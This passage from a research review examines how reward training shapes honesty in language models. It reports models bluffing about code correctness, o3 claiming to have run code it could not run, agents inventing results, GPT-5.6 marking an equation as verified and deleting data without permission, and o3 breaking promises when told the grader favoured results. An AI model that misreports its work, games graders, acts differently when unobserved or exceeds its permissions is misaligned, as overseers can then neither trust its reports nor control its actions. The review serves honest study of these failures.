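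Resolved questions are also scarce and cover a narrow range of topics. Chandak and colleagues report that 81% of the questions in ProphetArena, a benchmark built from market questions, are about sports. Researchers can't easily make up for the shortage by repeating questions, because the model starts to memorise the outcomes. Generating questions from news helps, but language models usually write both the questions and the answers, and their mistakes add noise to the reward.

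A live system avoids most leaks, but its rewards are delayed. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes one that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and updates the model once the outcomes are known. The paper reports that predictions improved over time.

Single outcomes are also noisy. In the example above, an honest 70% forecast scores worse than an exaggerated 90% forecast on seven events out of ten. The honest forecast's average lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 such events. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in Brier score on a few hundred questions may therefore be luck, especially since most of these studies trained each model only once.

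### From events to ordinary facts

Chandak and colleagues ran the only one of these training experiments that tested whether calibration learned from forecasting events carries over to ordinary factual questions. They gave their forecasting model SimpleQA and two exams, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, without news articles, and its calibration improved on all three. An earlier workshop version of their paper, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, also reports fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA.

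This is encouraging, because the reward didn't depend on any of those facts. But forecasting questions are hard (in one training run, accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 22.4%), so the model may have just learned to give lower confidence on everything, as Damani and colleagues' RLCR model partly did. Comparing AUROC before and after training would show whether the forecasting model's confidence scores also became better at separating correct factual answers from wrong ones.

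The benefits carried over poorly even between types of forecasting question. Training only on yes-or-no questions barely improved Chandak and colleagues' model on open-ended ones, and training only on open-ended questions didn't improve its yes-or-no forecasts.

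## What happens to claims that the reward cannot check?

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair programs and rewards it when the repaired program passes tests. The model also writes a short report, such as "I found the cause, fixed it and ran the tests three times." The tests check only the program, so if it passes, a false report gets the same reward as a true one.

The *relocation argument* predicts that outcome training will move confident errors out of the claims it checks and into the ones it doesn't. It has three premises:

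- A reward checks some of the claims in a model's output and leaves others unchecked.
- Training changes general habits, such as how readily a model asserts things, so the unchecked claims change too.
- False unchecked claims cost the model nothing, and some of them raise its reward.

Rewards leave some claims unchecked. Even the fact-checking rewards, which covered the most claims, often let models earn points for true but irrelevant ones. Habits can also spread to tasks that a reward does not cover. In attempt inflation, rewards for mathematics made models more likely to answer factual questions. Good habits might spread in the same way. A model that learns to test its programs more carefully may also write more accurate reports about them.

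It would count against the argument if a model trained with a partial check also made fewer false claims that the check did not cover, without saying less. The forecasting model of Chandak and colleagues came close to this. Its calibration improved on SimpleQA, but lower confidence in all its answers could explain that result.

### A claim that no test can confirm

A model can prove that a program has a bug by finding one input on which the program gives the wrong result, but tests cannot prove that a program has no bugs. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used this asymmetry in *Honesty Is a Race* to work out when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff.

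They asked models whether a program was correct. The answer "buggy" earned r if a checker confirmed the model's counterexample and 0 if it didn't. The answer "correct" earned b without any check. Calling a buggy program "correct" is a *bluff*, a false answer that always earns b. An *attempt* to give a counterexample succeeds with probability p, so it earns pr on average.

Suppose a group of n answers contains k attempts and n − k bluffs. The expected average reward is (k × pr + (n − k) × b) ÷ n. Subtracting it from the reward for each kind of answer gives the expected advantages, without GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation:

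- attempt: (pr − b) × (n − k)/n
- bluff: (b − pr) × k/n

In any mixed group, training favours attempts if pr/b is above 1 and bluffs if it is below 1.

For example, let r be 1 and p be 75%. A model answers eight times about a buggy program. Four of the answers are bluffs and four are attempts, and three of the attempts succeed.

| Answer | Number | Advantage if b = 0.9 | Advantage if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
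| "Buggy", valid counterexample | 3 | +0.175 | +0.325 |
| "Buggy", invalid counterexample | 1 | −0.825 | −0.675 |
| "Correct" (bluff) | 4 | +0.075 | −0.075 |

With b = 0.9, pr/b is 0.83. The advantages sum to −0.30 for the attempts and +0.30 for the bluffs, so the model learns to call the program correct. With b = 0.6, pr/b is 1.25, and the sum is positive for the attempts and negative for the bluffs. In both cases the invalid counterexample scores worst, even though the verdict that comes with it is true.

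### Why honesty can dip before it recovers

The training data also contain correct programs, on which "correct" is the right answer. When the model learns to say "correct" about those, it becomes likelier to say the same about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov included this effect in their condition for a training step to make the model more honest about buggy programs:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) ÷ (W_t × b)

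- p̃ is the success rate of attempts, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts.
- s measures how strongly an update on one kind of program affects the verdict on the other kind, compared with its effect among buggy programs.
- c is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a correct program. In the code task, c equals b.
- W_o and W_t are the sums of h(1 − h) over the correct and the buggy programs, where h is the probability of the verdict "buggy". Each term is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same verdict.

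In the earlier example with b = 0.6, suppose that s is 1, that there are equally many correct and buggy programs, and that the model starts out undecided about all of them. Then κ is 1, and honesty rises only if pr/b is above 2. Here it is 1.25, so the model drifts towards bluffing. But the model soon learns to recognise the correct programs. If it calls them correct 99% of the time and is still undecided about the buggy ones, κ is 0.04. A ratio of 1.25 is then high enough for honesty to recover, as long as the model still makes some attempts.

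The code models showed this dip. At a ratio of 1.25, one model identified only 26% of buggy programs after 10 training steps. In a run without any correct programs, it identified 92%, but by step 30 of that run it was labeling every correct program as buggy.

Paying too much for counterexamples also teaches the model to call correct programs buggy. This happens above a ceiling of

p̃r/b = 1 + (W_o × c) ÷ (s′ × W_t × b)

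where s′ measures the effect of updates on buggy programs on the verdict for correct ones. If s′ is 1, the ceiling in the example starts at 2, so lowering b to 0.3 would raise the ratio to 2.5 and cause this error. For the two code models, the researchers predicted a ceiling of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct after 100 steps, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct.

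### The race between bluffing and improving

Bottman and Oblomkov also used Datalog, a simple logic language, to test whether a model could tell if a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. A checker can confirm either answer, but the researchers gave a reward of b for an unproved "yes" to imitate the problem that arises with code. In a third task, on school mathematics, "I don't know" was the answer with the guaranteed reward.

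They called a run *collapsed* if the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant test items at the end, and *surviving* if it did so on at least 60%. In the mathematics task, this was the share of problems the model answered. These are the ratios closest to the threshold at which every run with the checker had the same outcome:

| Task | p before training | All runs collapsed at pr/b = | All runs survived at pr/b = |
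|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but some runs with a ratio below 1 didn't collapse either. The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at making them, and p rises during training. If p rises far enough before bluffs have replaced the attempts, honesty recovers.

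To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of r at random, with probability p as measured before training. The expected reward was the same at the start, but valid attempts earned no more than invalid ones. In nine matched pairs of Datalog runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker survived, while all nine with the lottery collapsed.

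This suggests a schedule that Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". The developer first gives a high reward for valid proofs, then lowers it once the model has improved enough to stay honest at the lower reward. On the harder Datalog task, a first phase that rewarded only valid proofs raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. At the lower reward, pr/b was 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. The improved model ended up 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for the original model trained at the lower reward from the start.

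The collapsed models' internal activity still distinguished "yes" cases from "no" cases. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had fitted a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate the two. In ten collapsed models from the easier Datalog task, the same probe still ranked the cases accurately, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99, but its original cutoff put 55–98% of the "no" cases on the "yes" side. Someone using such a probe to catch bluffs would have to reset the cutoff on cases with known answers.

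These experiments are good evidence that a reward can lead models to state falsehoods confidently even when they could avoid doing so. They don't show how often ordinary rewards have this effect, because the researchers chose rewards that favored bluffing. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, most results near the threshold are based on a few runs, and none of the tasks involved recalling facts.

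### False reports of work done

Much larger models also make claims that a reward is unlikely to have checked. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Transluce, April 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests. When asked for a large prime number, it described generating and testing one in Python. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, it blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

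Transluce suggested several causes:

- Human raters may have rewarded claims about tools that they couldn't check.
- Outcome training may have rewarded right answers but not admissions of failure.
- The model may have trained with a code tool and kept acting as if it had one.
- OpenAI's reasoning models lose access to their reasoning from earlier turns. A user who asks how the model found an answer is therefore asking for information it no longer has, and it may invent a plausible account.

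The suggestions about raters and outcome training fit the relocation argument. The other suggested causes could produce the same reports whatever the reward. Halstead and Westover found that o3-mini, a smaller model, also claimed to have done work beyond its abilities. They suspect deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules, as a cause. *Why do models task game* considers two more explanations for false claims that a task is complete. The model may be following a crude rule of thumb, or it may be mistakenly trying to do what the user wants. Outsiders can't easily tell these causes apart without access to the training.

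The behaviour also occurs in other developers' models and outside coding. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents whose download tool was unavailable sometimes made up the file's contents instead of reporting the failure. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5 had to report a refrigerator's temperature but invented a "backup refrigerator" and gave a temperature for that. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* covers 16 models that worked as agents for dozens to hundreds of hours each. They made many false claims that served their own tasks, but AI Digest found no case in which a model lied after stating in its reasoning that it intended to.

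OpenAI measured such reports before release for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and used an automated judge to look for misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty about 10% less often. The judge seems to have flagged fabricated facts more often, though OpenAI says the overall rate of these flags is very low and the judge is imprecise in this category.

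The results were worse for long coding tasks inside OpenAI, where seriously unwanted actions were more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. Most of OpenAI's examples, such as deleting data without permission, aren't false claims. But in one case the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified", although it had information showing that this was false. The script contained the expected result rather than computing it. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence is partly responsible for the higher rate of unwanted actions. Neither comparison isolates the effect of outcome training, because both models had been through it.

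### Errors that readers miss

Training can also leave behind errors that are harder for people to notice. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Most people notice if a model describes a cloudy sky as clear, but if it wrongly describes a boat as wooden, they may not be able to tell from the picture. The researchers called these errors *obvious* and *elusive* hallucinations, and sorted them by how accurately and quickly volunteers had judged them.

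Researchers trained the small open model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded only accuracy. They then showed ten people image descriptions that contained errors, without saying which model had written them.

| Training | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, obvious type | Accuracy, elusive type | Errors that people detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 53.4% | 32.7% | 70.0% |
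| Accuracy reward | 77.3% | 80.6% | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy reward with larger penalties for elusive errors | 79.0% | 82.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

With the accuracy reward, the model made fewer errors of both types, but people detected a smaller share of the errors that remained. Training removed 58% of the errors on obvious questions and 36% of those on elusive ones, so a larger share of the remaining errors was elusive. The detection rate can therefore fall even if the model hasn't learned to hide anything.

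A user might still encounter fewer undetected errors. If the detection rates applied to the answers in the accuracy test, undetected errors would fall from about 12 to 9 per hundred answers. This estimate is rough because the detection rates come from image descriptions and the accuracy figures from a mixture of tasks. The human study covered only one model. The study supports the narrower claim that as errors become rarer, each remaining one can become more dangerous because readers are less likely to catch it.

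### Honesty that depends on the grader

A model might also learn to tell which claims will be graded and treat those differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 released to the public.

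The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using it.

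| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when they said the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader's supposed preferences much more closely. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users or leadership grew during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

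The late version made more false promises than the early one when the documents described the grader as favoring results, but fewer when they described it as favoring honesty. Of the behaviors tested, falsifying reports is the closest to making ordinary factual claims. The tests don't show whether the late version was more likely to invent a birthday, or how it would behave without the documents.

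### Checking more of the output

Developers can check more of what a model writes, which is the obvious reply to the relocation argument. In Bottman and Oblomkov's Datalog task, the models stayed 90–99.5% honest when only answers with a valid proof earned a reward. Pang and colleagues' larger penalties for elusive errors raised accuracy on those questions by 6 to 10 percentage points over the ordinary accuracy reward in three models. People also detected a larger share of the remaining errors than of the untrained model's errors.

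A developer may not have to check every claim to discourage false ones. Suppose a false claim gains g points if nobody checks it and loses L points if somebody does. If the developer checks a randomly chosen share a of the claims, a false one loses points on average when a × L is larger than (1 − a) × g. With a penalty nine times the gain, checking slightly more than 10% of claims is enough. Random checks work for a claim such as "I ran the tests", because the system can log which tools the model used. They don't work for "this program has no bugs", which ordinary tests can't confirm.

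Developers can also reward a model for admitting failure, as Shi and colleagues did with unanswerable mathematics problems. However, an admission of failure can be false. In Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics task, the model initially got about 70% of its answers right. It kept answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it ended up saying "I don't know" to at least 97% of the problems. A developer who rewards admissions therefore has to know which tasks the model can do, or keep the reward low enough that honest attempts still earn more.

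Results from deployed models are promising but don't isolate the effect of wider checks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI mentions improvements ranging from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, and the flags cover much more than false reports. Astra is also less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, so some of the decline could come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

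Højmark and colleagues point to a similar difficulty in training. A model that tells the truth because it expects a check gets the same reward as one that would tell the truth anyway, so adding checks doesn't necessarily teach a model to be honest when it expects none. To find out whether it does, developers would have to compare the model's reports on tasks where it expects grading with those on tasks where it doesn't, and check both against a record of what it did.
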